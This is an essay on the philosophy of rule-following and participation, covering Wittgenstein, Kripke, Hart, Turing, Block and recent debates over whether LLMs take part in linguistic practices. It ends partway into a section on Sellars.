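# Conforming to Human Social Rules and Taking Part in Human Practices: The Case of Artificial Systems

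## What it means to conform to a rule, to follow it and to take part in a practice

Philosophers of language, law and social science distinguish between conforming to a rule, following it and taking part in a practice. An agent conforms to a rule when its behaviour matches what the rule requires, whatever produced that behaviour. It follows the rule when it does what the rule requires because the rule requires it. A practice is a shared activity, such as chess, arithmetic or assertion, with its own standards for doing it correctly or well. Philosophers disagree about what taking part in a practice requires beyond conformity.

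Artificial systems have made the dispute a practical one. Chess programs make legal moves and play better than any human. Developers train large language models (LLMs) on large amounts of text to predict how text continues, and usually train them further to answer and act as the developers want. These models give relevant answers and submit code that programmers accept. One can say that such systems play chess, join in conversation and develop software, or only that their output matches the rules of the people who do those things.

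Much of the discussion goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In §200 he imagines two people from a tribe that has no games who sit down at a chessboard and go through the moves of a game of chess. Whatever goes through a chess player's head also goes through theirs. The example raises the question of what, if anything, they lack.

Wittgenstein writes that if we saw the two people, we would say that they were playing chess. He then imagines that certain rules translate each chess move into a yell or a stamp of the foot, and that the two people yell and stamp in a way that can be translated back into a complete chess game. He asks whether we would still want to call this playing, and what would entitle us to. Both versions match the rules equally well. But in the second an observer has to supply the translation, and an observer free to choose any translation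 could get a chess game out of many things, including the clatter of a train.

What both pairs lack is easier to see from §199. There Wittgenstein calls following a rule, making a report, giving an order and playing chess customs, and he says that there cannot have been only one occasion on which only one person followed a rule. Nobody taught the two tribespeople the game. If one of them slid a bishop along a file, nobody in the tribe could object that bishops don't do that. This sits a little awkwardly with the concession in §200. One way to reconcile the two remarks is to read the concession as being about us: we come to the scene with our own custom of chess, we recognise the board, and we say what we would say at home. (Whether we have the right to say it is a question Wittgenstein puts only about the yelling and stamping, but it is hard to see why a familiar board should make it go away.)

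A chess program is in nearly the opposite position from the tribe, since it is used where chess is an established custom, with clubs, rule books, teachers and arbiters. The doubt about the program is instead whether it takes part in that custom or only operates alongside it.

### Four claims and an inference

Four claims about a chess program are easy to run together:

- Conformity: its moves match the rules of chess.
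- Rule-following: it keeps to the rules because they are the rules.
- Participation: it takes part in the practice of chess.
- Membership: the community of chess players counts it as one of its own, with the rights and duties this brings.

Conformity, participation and membership do not always go together, even in ordinary cases. A child who copies a grandmaster's game out of a newspaper conforms to rules that the child may never have heard of. A tourist who plays a game in a park takes part in chess for an hour without joining a club. Still, a tempting argument leads from conformity to participation and membership, as follows.

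1. In every case that anyone has checked, the system's behaviour conforms to the rules of the practice.
2. The system produces this behaviour in pursuit of a goal that belongs to the practice, such as checkmate, a relevant answer or working code.
3. Whatever has such a record and pursues such a goal follows the rules of the practice.
4. Whatever follows the rules of a practice takes part in it.
5. Whatever takes part in a practice is a member of the community that keeps it up.
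6. So the system takes part in the practice and is a member of its community.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which the goal helps support. A gust of wind might push a pawn two squares forward by luck, and the child copying moves from the newspaper will be lost as soon as the opponent departs from the printed game. A system that aims at checkmate has to find legal moves in positions it has never met, against an opponent it cannot predict. Its aim explains why it continues to conform to the rules in new positions, which neither luck nor copying could explain.

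The rules for moving chess pieces are constitutive rules, meaning that chess would not exist without them, and only those rules make checkmate possible. Aiming at checkmate therefore seems to mean aiming at something *within the rules*. A player who only wants to be seen winning has a reason to cheat when nobody is looking, but a player who wants checkmate does not, because a "mate" reached through an illegal move doesn't count as checkmate.

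Wittgenstein's remarks on intention raise a difficulty for this. In §197 he asks how the wish to play chess connects with all the rules of chess, which surely do not pass through the mind of someone who says "Let's play". He answers that the connection lies in the list of rules, in the teaching of the game and in the everyday practice of playing it. In §205 an imagined opponent objects that intention needs no custom, since two people could begin a game of chess in a world without any other games and then be interrupted. Wittgenstein replies by asking how, if its rules define chess, those rules are present in the mind of someone who intends to play.

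If he is right, a goal counts as *checkmate*, rather than as some arrangement of carved wood, only against the background of the practice. Premise 2 then assumes part of what the argument was meant to establish. The argument need not fail for that reason, because the practice does exist and the programmers had it in mind when they wrote the program. But then the goal counts as checkmate because of the programmers, and it remains open what follows about the program.

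### A finite record fits many rules

Premise 1 has its own weakness, because it covers only the cases someone has checked. Wittgenstein's example in §185 is a pupil who learns to write number series in response to orders of the form "+n". The teacher tests him on numbers up to 1000, and he passes. When told to continue the "+2" series past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher protests, and the pupil answers that he thought this was how he had to do it, or he points at the series and says that he went on in the same way. Going over the old examples does not help, because pupil and teacher agree on all of them. This pupil naturally understands "+2" as other people would understand an order to start by adding 2 and to make the step larger by 2 after every thousand.

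The teacher will want to say that he meant 1002 all along. Wittgenstein lets him say so (§187), but cautions that he may not have thought of the step from 1000 to 1002 when he gave the order, and that even if he did, he did not also think of every other step, such as the one from 1866 to 1868. Saying that he "already knew" means roughly that he would have answered 1002 if someone had asked him.

Saul Kripke, an American philosopher and logician, made a sceptical argument out of this material in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). As Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, sets it up, someone has so far computed only with numbers smaller than 57 and now meets the problem 68 + 57. A sceptic asks what makes this person so sure that "+" used to mean plus and not *quus*, a function with this definition:

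x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Plus gives 125 for 68 and 57, since the tens add to 110 and the units to 15. Quus gives 5, because neither number is less than 57 and so the second line of its definition applies. The difference never showed in the past because the two functions agree on all 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56. Both give 22 for 12 and 10, for example, and 112 for 56 and 56. A longer record would not settle which function we were using, since the sceptic can replace 57 with a higher number, and infinitely many functions of this kind fit any finite record. In a passage reproduced in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, Kripke grants that we mean to apply the same function as before, but asks who is to say which function that was, given that we had only finitely many examples of it.

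The sceptic's question is whether there was any fact about what we meant, not whether we have enough evidence for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* stresses that the sceptic allows us perfect memory, good eyesight and faultless arithmetic. Any fact we offer in reply has to make it true that we meant plus, and also has to make 125 the answer we *ought* to give. An observer has an excellent reason to bet on 125 because plus is the simpler hypothesis, but that simplicity neither makes it true that we meant plus nor makes 125 the answer we ought to give.

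A common reply is that to mean plus is just to be disposed to give the sum when asked for it. *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following* (Pettit, 2023) recounts Kripke's objection that a disposition determines what I will say but not what I should say.

Even opening up a machine may not show which function it computes. Wittgenstein was writing about gears in §193, but his point bears on software too. A drawing of a machine seems to fix all its movements in advance because we use the drawing as a symbol for one particular way of moving, but the actual machine can bend, break or melt. Suppose a real adding machine prints 5 for 68 + 57. Its wiring explains why it printed 5, but whether it added incorrectly or quadded correctly depends on what its makers built it to do.

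The sceptic's argument applies to humans as well as machines. If he is right, no human's past contains the fact he asks for, yet we still say that people add. For premise 3, the argument shows only that we can't tell from a record of correct output alone, however long, which rule an agent follows, or whether it follows one. Adding a goal doesn't solve the problem, because we also ascribe goals from finite records. A thousand games that fit the aim of checkmate fit equally well some other aim that would first lead to different play in game 1,001.

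### Following a rule without interpreting it

A teacher will naturally try to interpret the order for the pupil who writes 1004 after 1000, by saying that adding 2 means writing the next number but one. But the pupil can take "the next number but one" in his own way after 1000, and the same goes for any further explanation. Wittgenstein says in §198 that every interpretation hangs in the air together with what it interprets. This leads to the paradox of §201. If following a rule always required an interpretation, no rule could determine what to do, since any action accords with the rule on some interpretation and conflicts with it on another. There would then be neither accord nor conflict.

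Kripke reads Wittgenstein as accepting the sceptical argument and then limiting its consequences by appealing to agreement within a community. Few commentators have followed him, apparently because Wittgenstein says in the second half of §201 that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding. We give one interpretation after another, as if each satisfied us until we thought of the next. Wittgenstein takes this to show that there is a way of grasping a rule which is *not* an interpretation, and which we show, from case to case, in what we call following the rule and going against it. He would keep the word "interpretation" for replacing one expression of a rule with another.

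Wittgenstein first explains the connection between a signpost and the way a walker goes by training: the walker learned to react to the sign in a particular way, and now does so. His opponent objects that this gives only a causal connection, which explains how people came to go by signposts but not what going by one consists in. Wittgenstein replies that he also said that people go by signposts "only in so far as" they have a settled custom of using them. Given this custom, a walker can go the wrong way, whereas reflexes alone would determine only which way the walker in fact goes.

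In §202 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein therefore concludes that following a rule is a practice. (The older English translation has "obeying a rule", which suggests orders more than customs.) Thinking that one is following a rule is different from following it. Nobody can follow a rule "privately", because then there would be no difference between the two.

These sections give some support to advocates of artificial participants. Wittgenstein has dropped the demand for an inner act of interpretation, so the lack of one is no longer a reason to deny that a program follows rules. The program has had training of a kind, and it operates where there is a custom. But the words "only in so far as" introduce a necessary condition, which leaves open whether training and a custom are enough. A pigeon trained to turn left at signposts that point left, in a country full of signposts,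 would have both and yet may not be following a rule.

### The observer and the driver

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart rejected earlier theories that explained law as commands people habitually obey for fear of punishment. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), in the chapter *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, he argues that no combination of the ideas of orders, obedience, habits and threats can produce the idea of a rule.

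One of Hart's examples is a traffic light. An observer who keeps records at a junction will find that cars nearly always stop when the light turns red, and can treat red as a sign that the next one will stop too. A driver who accepts the rule treats red as a signal *to* stop, which is a reason to brake and a ground for criticising anyone who drives through. Hart calls the driver's attitude the internal point of view.

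In *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), Shapiro describes the internal point of view as the practical attitude of accepting a rule, and thinks it is wrong to read the term as "how things look to insiders". People who take this attitude intend to conform, criticise others who fail to, do not criticise the critics, and use words like "ought" and "wrong" in their criticism. These marks also distinguish a social rule from a mere habit. A social rule is a standard that a group upholds by teaching it, criticising breaches and accepting such criticism. If most people in a town drink coffee in the morning, that is only a habit, because nobody thinks the tea drinkers owe an explanation.

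Hart's contrast allows for the "bad man" of the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, whom Shapiro discusses at some length. The bad man obeys the law solely to avoid sanctions. He conforms in pursuit of a goal but does not accept the rules, so goal-directed conformity can fall short of rule-following, at least for social rules. This does not refute premise 3, which covers only goals that belong to the practice, and avoiding sanctions is not one of those. But premise 3 then depends on the kind of goal an agent has, and Hart gives little weight to motives. People may accept a rule out of long-term self-interest, from tradition, or because they wish to do as others do, and judges may apply the law, as Shapiro puts it, simply to pick up their paychecks. To accept a rule, an agent must treat the pattern as a standard for its own conduct and everyone else's, and having a goal that fits the practice,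 however well, does not settle whether it does so.

The bad man also shows that the four claims are not successive steps, each requiring the one before. He is an insider, as Shapiro points out. He may vote, own a house and sue his neighbour, so he can be a member of a community whose rules he only conforms to. Hart denies that *everyone* could be like him, because a legal system exists only if at least its officials accept its rules. A practice can therefore survive with some mere conformers, provided that others keep it up, and a sceptic about machines may naturally class them as mere conformers.

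Looking for the marks of acceptance in a machine may not settle whether it follows a rule or only conforms to it. A driverless car that brakes at red lights shows only the first mark. An LLM can show more of them, since it readily produces sentences about what drivers ought to do and whom to blame. But criticising is also something people do by rules, so the same question arises about those sentences, which may be criticism or may only match what a critic would write.

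### The possibility of a mistake

Peter Winch, a British philosopher who applied Wittgenstein's remarks to the social sciences in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), argues that a rule-follower must be able to make a mistake. An agent's action can count as correct only if some other action would have counted as incorrect, and without that distinction there is no point in speaking of a rule. When one of the two players in the tribe without games slides the bishop along a file, we would call it a mistake by our rules, but it is unclear what standard of their own would make it one.

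What it means to follow a rule depends a good deal on what counts as a mistake. Pettit compares rule-following with an air-conditioning system, which controls for the temperature of a room. The system keeps the temperature within limits when hot or cold air comes in, though a mechanical glitch can always make it fail. On Pettit's account, a person who follows a rule also controls for a result, conformity with the rule, but does so consciously and intentionally, aware that the attempt may fail and that more care makes failure less likely. An air conditioner that fails has broken down, but it has not misjudged anything.

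People mostly add and talk without thinking about it, but Pettit argues that they can still be following rules because they have what he calls standby control. He compares them to a cowboy who lets the cattle find their own way but is still in control so long as he would notice an animal going astray and bring it back. Similarly, people let habit guide their judgments and step in when something seems wrong, as when someone bites into what looked like a tomato and finds that it is a pepper. Pettit adds that standby control is possible only for those who can also follow rules actively, with conscious effort.

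Winch's test has a lenient reading and a strict one. On the lenient reading, an agent passes if others can measure its output against a standard and find it wrong, so a pocket calculator passes. On the strict reading, the agent must be able to treat its own move as wrong and correct it *because* it was wrong. Suppose a memory fault makes a chess program move a knight three squares straight ahead. An arbiter would call the move illegal, and the program's owner would look for the bug and would hardly think of reproaching the program. A program that aims at checkmate can also make a different kind of error by choosing a legal move that loses. But that is a mistake in playing to win, and it leaves open whether an illegal move could ever be the program's own mistake, which is the question on the strict reading.

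Philosophers have given at least five answers to the question of what taking part in a practice requires beyond conforming to its rules. Some hold that it requires nothing more, and that a system takes part if it performs competently enough over a wide enough range of cases. Others think that a participant must answer for its moves, so that others can ask for its reasons and hold it to what follows from them. A third view requires that something be at stake for the participant, which excludes a player to whom winning or losing makes no difference. A fourth view draws on Wittgenstein's notion of a form of life, the shared activities and reactions within which rules and words have their use, and holds that participants must share enough of that life for their moves to count as moves in our game. A fifth view, for which Kripke's own solution is one model, holds that the community of practitioners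 decides who takes part, and that there is no further fact that could make its decision wrong.

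## The view that competent performance is enough

Parents accept a small child as a participant in conversation on the evidence of what she says and does, without first checking whether she follows the rules of English or only matches them. Neighbours do the same for a foreigner who moves to Lisbon and within two years is arguing with her landlord in Portuguese. If such evidence is enough for the child and the foreigner, anyone who demands more of a machine should explain why.

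On this view, a system follows the rules of a practice, and so takes part in it, if it performs competently in a wide range of cases, including those where the other party does something unexpected. A tourist with a phrasebook who can ask the way to the station in faultless Portuguese but can't follow the reply doesn't meet this standard, and nobody would say they speak Portuguese. The view leaves open whether a system that meets the standard is also a *member* of the community, with rights and duties.

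The comparison with children and foreigners may show that taking part consists in competent performance, or only that such performance is good evidence of taking part, because we know a great deal about how human beings come to perform as they do. No foreigner could quarrel about a boiler for two hours using only phrasebook Portuguese, so when one manages it, we can infer that he or she has whatever else taking part requires. We know much less about how machines come to perform as they do, and a person who asks for more than performance before accepting one need not be applying a double standard. But that person has to say what else is required and show that small children have it. The case for performance is strongest here, because many conditions that philosophers have proposed cannot be shown to hold for small children.

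### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

A common reason for demanding more than competent performance from a machine is that it only does what its program makes it do. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed testing machines by an imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell them apart. He also answered a similar objection, which he called the argument from informality of behaviour. This argument begins with the observation that no set of rules can tell a person what to do in every conceivable situation. For example, a person may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault may make both appear together. The person may then decide that stopping is safest, and that decision may cause some other difficulty later.

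Turing agrees with all this, but he rejects an argument that people sometimes base on it. The argument is that anyone who regulated his life by a definite set of rules would be no better than a machine, that no such set exists, and that humans are therefore not machines. As it stands, this is a fallacy, because something could be a machine without having such rules.

Turing suspects that the argument looks better than it is because it confuses two things. *Rules of conduct* are precepts such as "Stop if you see red lights", which a person can act on and be conscious of. *Laws of behaviour* are laws of nature as applied to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". If we replace rules of conduct with laws of behaviour, the argument becomes valid, since Turing thinks that anything such laws govern is a machine of some sort, and that they govern any such machine. But its premise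 is now that no complete laws of behaviour govern human beings, which nobody could establish. We can look for such laws only by observation, and we could never say that we had searched enough. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the answer to an untried number.

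The distinction is useful beyond the objection it was meant for. A driver who brakes at a red light acts on a rule of conduct while nerves and muscles behave according to laws of nature, and both descriptions can be true. So the fact that an LLM's replies all result from arithmetic on its parameters does not show that it takes no part in conversation. This answers an objection, but it doesn't show that any machine acts on a rule of conduct. A critic of machines would gladly accept Turing's description of such rules, since it mentions being conscious of them. Turing admits that he has no very convincing arguments of a positive kind.

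Turing also discusses the claim that machines cannot make mistakes, which bears on Winch's test for rule-following. He separates errors of functioning, caused by mechanical or electrical faults, from errors of conclusion, which can arise only when the machine's output signals have a meaning. A machine that keeps typing "0 = 1" makes an error of conclusion. That is enough to pass Winch's test on the lenient reading, but in 1950 the signals plainly got their meaning from the people reading the typescript.

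Turing offered a plan to educate a machine in place of a positive argument. He proposed building something like a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and teaching it partly through rewards and punishments, which he defines as signals that make it more or less likely to repeat what it has just done. He notes that this definition presupposes no feelings. He doubts that the machine could be sent to school, because the other children would make too much fun of it. But he cites Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American author, as evidence that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. If he is right, a machine could acquire its competence much as a child does, and its lack of an upbringing would be a weaker reason for treating it differently from a child.

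### Mastery as use

Wittgenstein says in §43 of the *Philosophical Investigations* that for a large class of cases the meaning of a word is its use in the language. Gubelmann (2023) bases a test for machines on this idea in *A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception of the Linguistic Understanding of Artificial Neural Networks*. He holds that understanding a language consists entirely in a competence. He writes that when a pupil continues a number series, we cannot know, and need not know, what representation the pupil relies on. On his account, following the rule is just being able to continue the series correctly.

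The test has two parts. First, a system must perform, at or close to the human level, tasks whose success we can define only in linguistic terms. Gubelmann takes this idea from the philosopher Charles Taylor. An ape that presses the button marked "banana" rather than 500 others succeeds if it gets a banana, and we can say so without mentioning language. An ape that tried to describe the banana as vividly as possible would be doing something linguistic, and so is a program that translates. Second, the system must be flexible. Wittgenstein discusses when we should say that a pupil can read (§§156–157), and Gubelmann reads him as requiring that the pupil get the words right in a variety of texts they can't have learned by heart. Gubelmann extends this from new texts to new tasks. A program that translated from Chinese as well as a professional but could never learn to answer a simple question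 about a Chinese text would not understand Chinese.

In late 2022 he judged that existing models came close to passing but did not pass. BERT, a language model from Google, made mistakes with negation that no competent speaker would make, and it needed some further training for each new kind of task. He expected later systems of a similar kind to do better. Today's LLMs can translate, summarise and argue in a single conversation without retraining, so by his criteria the best of them probably now pass.

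The word "correctly" is a problem for Gubelmann's criterion, because the pupil who wrote 1004 after 1000 also thought he was going on correctly. We can use the criterion to decide when to say that someone follows *our* rule, but only by taking for granted a standard of correctness that other people maintain. Gubelmann concedes in a footnote that most Wittgenstein scholars might disagree with him, because they think understanding involves a kind of normativity that, for practical purposes, only humans can satisfy.

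If performance is the test, machines might also set up a practice among themselves. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) reports on artificial agents that started with no vocabulary and learned to use signals of their own to carry out a joint task. The paper counts the result as a language game, Wittgenstein's term for a structured activity in which words have their use, because the signals have a regular use and public criteria of correctness within a coordinated activity. Unlike Wittgenstein's chess-moving tribe, these agents have a joint task against which a signal can be wrong. But even if they do have a practice, that does not make them participants in human practices.

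Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further than Gubelmann. Their "Whole Hog Thesis" is that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent—on par with humans", a claim that *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes and disputes. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they start from plain observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France. They add assumptions that some capacities imply others, for example that whatever answers questions has knowledge and whatever has knowledge has beliefs, and conclude that ChatGPT is a complete agent.

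Cappelen and Dever devote much of their case to rebutting bad arguments against it. Sceptics often say that an LLM is just autocomplete, and Cappelen and Dever reply that a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton but not *just* that. They also object to inferring from an LLM's blunders that it has no linguistic or cognitive capacities. Children give irrelevant answers, make things up and burst into tears because an imaginary friend told them to, and nobody concludes from this that children have no minds.

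These replies seem right as far as they go. But if bad performance is poor evidence against a mind, we need a further argument to show that good performance is strong evidence for one, and the case then depends entirely on the opening observations. A critic will say that "ChatGPT answers questions" is true in the sense that a railway timetable answers questions. Cappelen and Dever devote a chapter to arguing that such talk is neither loose nor a pretence. They also deny being functionalists, who identify a mental state with the role it plays in producing behaviour. So they treat competent performance as a way of *observing* that something is an agent, not as all there is to being one.

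### Participation without responsibility

Leighton (2025), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, tries to show that LLMs take part in language without crediting them with minds. He grants that they have no beliefs, intentions or awareness. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Theories of meaning disagree about what gives words their meaning. Followers of the philosopher Paul Grice look to the speaker's intention to produce a response in hearers partly through their recognising that very intention. Others look to causal links with the world, to biological functions, or to inference and social practice.
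2. These theories nevertheless share a core. They all recognise that people use language to coordinate, that what they say has consequences for what else they may infer, that hearers take it up, and that speakers repair misunderstandings.
3. A system with the capacities for uptake, repair and correction takes part in linguistic practice, whatever else it lacks.
4. LLMs have these capacities.
5. So LLMs take part in linguistic practice.

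For the fourth step, Leighton imagines an exchange in which a user asks what Paris is known for and the model lists the Eiffel Tower, the Louvre and so on. The user explains that he meant Paris, Texas. The model's next reply contains an apology and mentions the town's replica Eiffel Tower, which has a cowboy hat on top.

Most of the argument lies in the third step. Leighton supports it by pointing out that the richer requirements would exclude much ordinary speech. A two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" does not intend anyone to recognise her intentions. The words "I hereby sentence you" work because of the judge's office, not because the judge has such elaborate intentions. He thinks that any further condition must explain something, since otherwise it excludes LLMs by definition.

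Still, rival theorists can agree that something is part of language without agreeing that it is enough for language. Every theory of chess includes moving pieces, but it doesn't follow that whatever moves the pieces is playing. Griceans understand uptake as uptake *of what somebody meant*, so they can accept the second step only in a sense that blocks the third. Leighton partly guards against this by asking in what sense LLMs participate, and for which purposes, rather than whether they "genuinely" do. This makes his conclusion easier to defend, but also weaker than it first appears.

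Leighton's claim becomes weaker again when he says what sort of participants LLMs are. A *norm-sensitive* system tracks norms and adjusts its output to them through learned patterns. A *norm-responsible* agent recognises that the norms bind it, owns its claims as commitments and can be held to account for them. Leighton calls LLMs norm-sensitive participants and denies that they are norm-responsible at all. His example is a model that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. When a user objects, the model produces an apology and gives Canberra, but in a new conversation it may give Sydney again. Leighton concludes that it never really revised anything.

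This is doubtful evidence, since a person with severe amnesia might do the same. Leighton himself says that giving a model a memory would not help, because retrieving an earlier statement is not the same as owning it. He doesn't think it would help for the model to write out its reasoning before it answers either, since it would still have to identify that reasoning as its own, treat it as binding on what it does later, and take responsibility for resolving any conflict. He presents this lack as a feature of current architectures, but also as a conceptual difference that better training will not overcome, and it isn't clear that it can be both.

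An opponent could fairly say that Pettit's air conditioner also adjusts when the room departs from a standard, and that Leighton has conceded the point in dispute. Leighton calls LLMs tools, assigns the commitments in their outputs to developers, deployers and users, and advises people not to treat those outputs as a knowledgeable colleague's advice. People who deny that LLMs participate may want little more than that. He also explains how an LLM's output can have content by comparing it to maps and written inscriptions, whose content depends on the people who use and correct them, but nobody thinks that a map takes part in navigation.

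The first half of his conclusion still holds in part. When a city builds a street, its map stays wrong until somebody redraws it, whereas an LLM changes its own answer during the conversation. And the two-year-old takes part in conversation before she can answer for anything she says, though adults correct her expecting that one day she will, which may be why they let her take part early. The concession seems serious for assertions and promises, because making one consists largely in becoming answerable for it. It matters less for word games or small talk, where there is little to answer for.

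*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) objects to the whole approach. It argues that an LLM's outputs may match the regularities of human language without the LLM taking part in the practices of use, correction, uptake and mutual calibration that give those regularities their significance. Leighton can reply that LLMs do show uptake and respond to correction. Mutual calibration is harder for him to show, because it also requires humans to adjust to the LLM.

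Kennedy and Phillips (2023), in *The Participation Game*, propose a test of something close to this. Four to six players, including at least one known to be a machine, write down words that begin with a given letter and fit a list of categories. They then argue over doubtful entries and settle them by majority vote. A word that the others approve scores two points, or one if another player also wrote it. To win, the machine will have to persuade people now and then to stretch a category. The game therefore rewards a machine for influencing how people use words, whereas Turing's imitation game rewards it for passing as human. Kennedy and Phillips do not claim that a winner would think or understand as humans do. But a machine that regularly won such arguments would be doing some of the calibrating, and it is hard to see what else the performance view could require of a player.

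### Words with a history

A more cautious claim is that the *words* an LLM produces belong to our language, whatever we say about the LLM. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, begin with two cases. In the first, ants crossing the sand at a picnic happen to leave a pattern that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence to someone. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved that arithmetic is incomplete.

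Suppose Luke knows of Peano only from one short, mistaken article. He couldn't tell Peano from Gödel, and the one substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. His word "Peano" still refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen draw on externalism, the view of Kripke and the American philosopher Hilary Putnam that what a word refers to depends largely on facts outside the speaker's head. Luke belongs to a speech community whose use of the name goes back, through a chain of earlier uses, to Peano. Similarly, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm", because they defer to those who can.

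A common argument against LLMs is that they receive only strings of symbols, and that no arrangement of symbols can settle what the symbols are about. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings have histories that connect them to their referents, whether or not the model has any access to those histories. If a model learns from the article Luke read and then produces the same false sentence, its word "Peano" may refer to Peano just as Luke's does.

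The answer may be yes, but it depends on whether the model is part of the speech community, which Mandelkern and Linzen leave open. They think first appearances favour including it, since LLMs interact in linguistically ordinary ways. They allow that a speaker may need an implicit intention to use words as the community does, but warn against holding models to a higher standard than children, who may have no clear idea of a speech community. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and communicates only by text on a screen. They suppose most people would accept him as part of the community.

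Others would not so easily count LLMs as members of a linguistic community. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that literal meaning requires intentions of a kind that LLMs cannot plausibly have, and they reject the externalist appeal to deference. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) warns against making the conditions for membership trivial. Putnam required speakers to intend to use a word for the same kind of stuff that others use it for, and the paper calls for experiments on whether LLMs can defer to human speakers in this way.

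Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, this kind of belonging is very thin. Luke joins the community that uses the name "Peano" by reading one sentence. Joining gives him no rights or duties, and nobody in the community has to have heard of him. It also doesn't follow that the LLM *itself* refers to anything, which they treat as a separate question. Reference may not even require belonging. The sentences in a library book refer to things, though the library takes no part in conversation. Mandelkern and Linzen mention a proposal by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald on which LLMs stand outside our speech communities but their words still refer, because the models are causally sensitive to whether their data is intelligible.

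The idea of inheritance can also be used against the machine. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) holds that an LLM's apparent competence with meaning is not its own achievement, because the LLM inherits it from the people who wrote its training texts. But every child inherits her language too. The child might differ from the LLM in what she goes on to do with that language, which would be a difference in performance.

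### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block gives an example meant to show that no performance, however good, could be enough. Suppose that a team of programmers lists every conversation of up to an hour in which one of the two parties always replies sensibly, and stores the list in a machine. Each time someone types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and prints the next line. For an hour, it can talk as sensibly as the programmers could. Block concludes that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster, and that whatever intelligence it seems to show belongs to the programmers.

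Block was writing about intelligence, but the example works as well for taking part. The machine resembles the child who copies a grandmaster's game out of a newspaper, except that its newspaper contains every game. If a user says that he meant Paris, Texas, the machine has a stored reply. So it seems to satisfy the third step of Leighton's argument. Leighton could exclude it because norm-sensitivity, as he defines it, works through *learned* patterns, but then he is relying on how the machine got its replies. Gubelmann would say that the machine has only learned its texts by heart. But we ordinarily discover that about someone by trying a new text, and nobody can give this machine a new text during the hour-long conversation.

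Looking things up does not by itself disqualify a player. Grandmasters play the first dozen moves of many games from memory, and we still count them as playing during those moves. Chess programs similarly read endgame moves from tables that cover every position with seven pieces or fewer. But a grandmaster can work out a move when the opponent departs from the memorized lines, whereas Block's machine has only its stored replies. Those replies are enough for an hour of conversation, after which the machine cannot respond.

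The usual reply is that real systems are nothing like a lookup table, because they generalise to new cases. Simple arithmetic supports this reply. Suppose a user chooses among only a thousand possible messages at each turn, and an hour-long conversation has thirty turns. A complete table would then need 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, entries for the last turn alone, and the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. GPT-3, an LLM that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. A system of that size that can handle open-ended conversation must work out most of its replies in some way, because it is far too small to store them.

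Sceptics can accept this and still ask what kind of working out it is. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a continuing dispute between those who attribute the success of LLMs to human-like capacities and those who attribute it to shallow pattern matching. Both explanations allow for some generalisation. Anyone who uses the size of the table against Block is also treating performance as *evidence*, since the argument is that good conversation from a machine of feasible size shows that something other than lookup is going on inside it. But if what goes on inside matters, Block was right that performance alone doesn't settle the question.

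A system can also generalise without taking part in a practice. An eight-digit calculator can add any of about 10¹⁶ ordered pairs of numbers without a table of answers. It gives 125 for 68 + 57 even if nobody has entered that sum before, yet few people would say that it takes part in arithmetic. An advocate of the performance view might answer that engineers built the rule into the calculator, whereas an LLM picked up its patterns from examples, as a child does. That difference is real, but it concerns the machine's history, not its performance. A better answer is that the calculator's range is too narrow, since it can't explain a sum, notice that a question is odd, or withdraw a wrong result when someone points it out. LLMs produce text that serves all three purposes. The case for saying that they take part therefore depends less on their handling of new cases than on whether such text counts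 as explaining and withdrawing, which the ability to generalise doesn't settle.

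## The view that a participant must answer for its moves

According to the second view of participation, a participant must answer for its moves. Others may ask for its reasons, hold it to what follows from its claims and expect it to withdraw a claim that it can't defend. If a man tells his neighbour that the pharmacy opens on Sundays and she finds it closed, she can ask him why he said so, and he owes her an answer. On this view, a system that merely conforms to the rules of conversation has no such obligation. An LLM's text would count as explaining or withdrawing a claim only if the LLM were answerable for what it said before.

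### Between accident and obedience

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars opens *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954) with a regress. If learning a language means learning to obey its rules, learners must first understand those rules. To do that they need a language, and they must already have learned to obey its rules too. The regress stops if learners merely come to conform to the rules, but then it seems to be an accident that what they say fits them. Sellars thinks there is a case between obeying and merely conforming, in which behaviour occurs *because* it fits a pattern even though the agent has no idea of the pattern.

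Sellars's example is the dance of a honeybee that has come back from a field of clover. Each turn and wiggle is part of a dance that shows other bees where the field lies. The bee has no plan of the dance in mind and obeys no rules for it, but the wiggle is not an accident. Colonies whose bees were wired for this dance did better than others, so bees today inherit that wiring. A full explanation of why this bee wiggles therefore has to mention the whole dance. He calls such behaviour pattern-governed.

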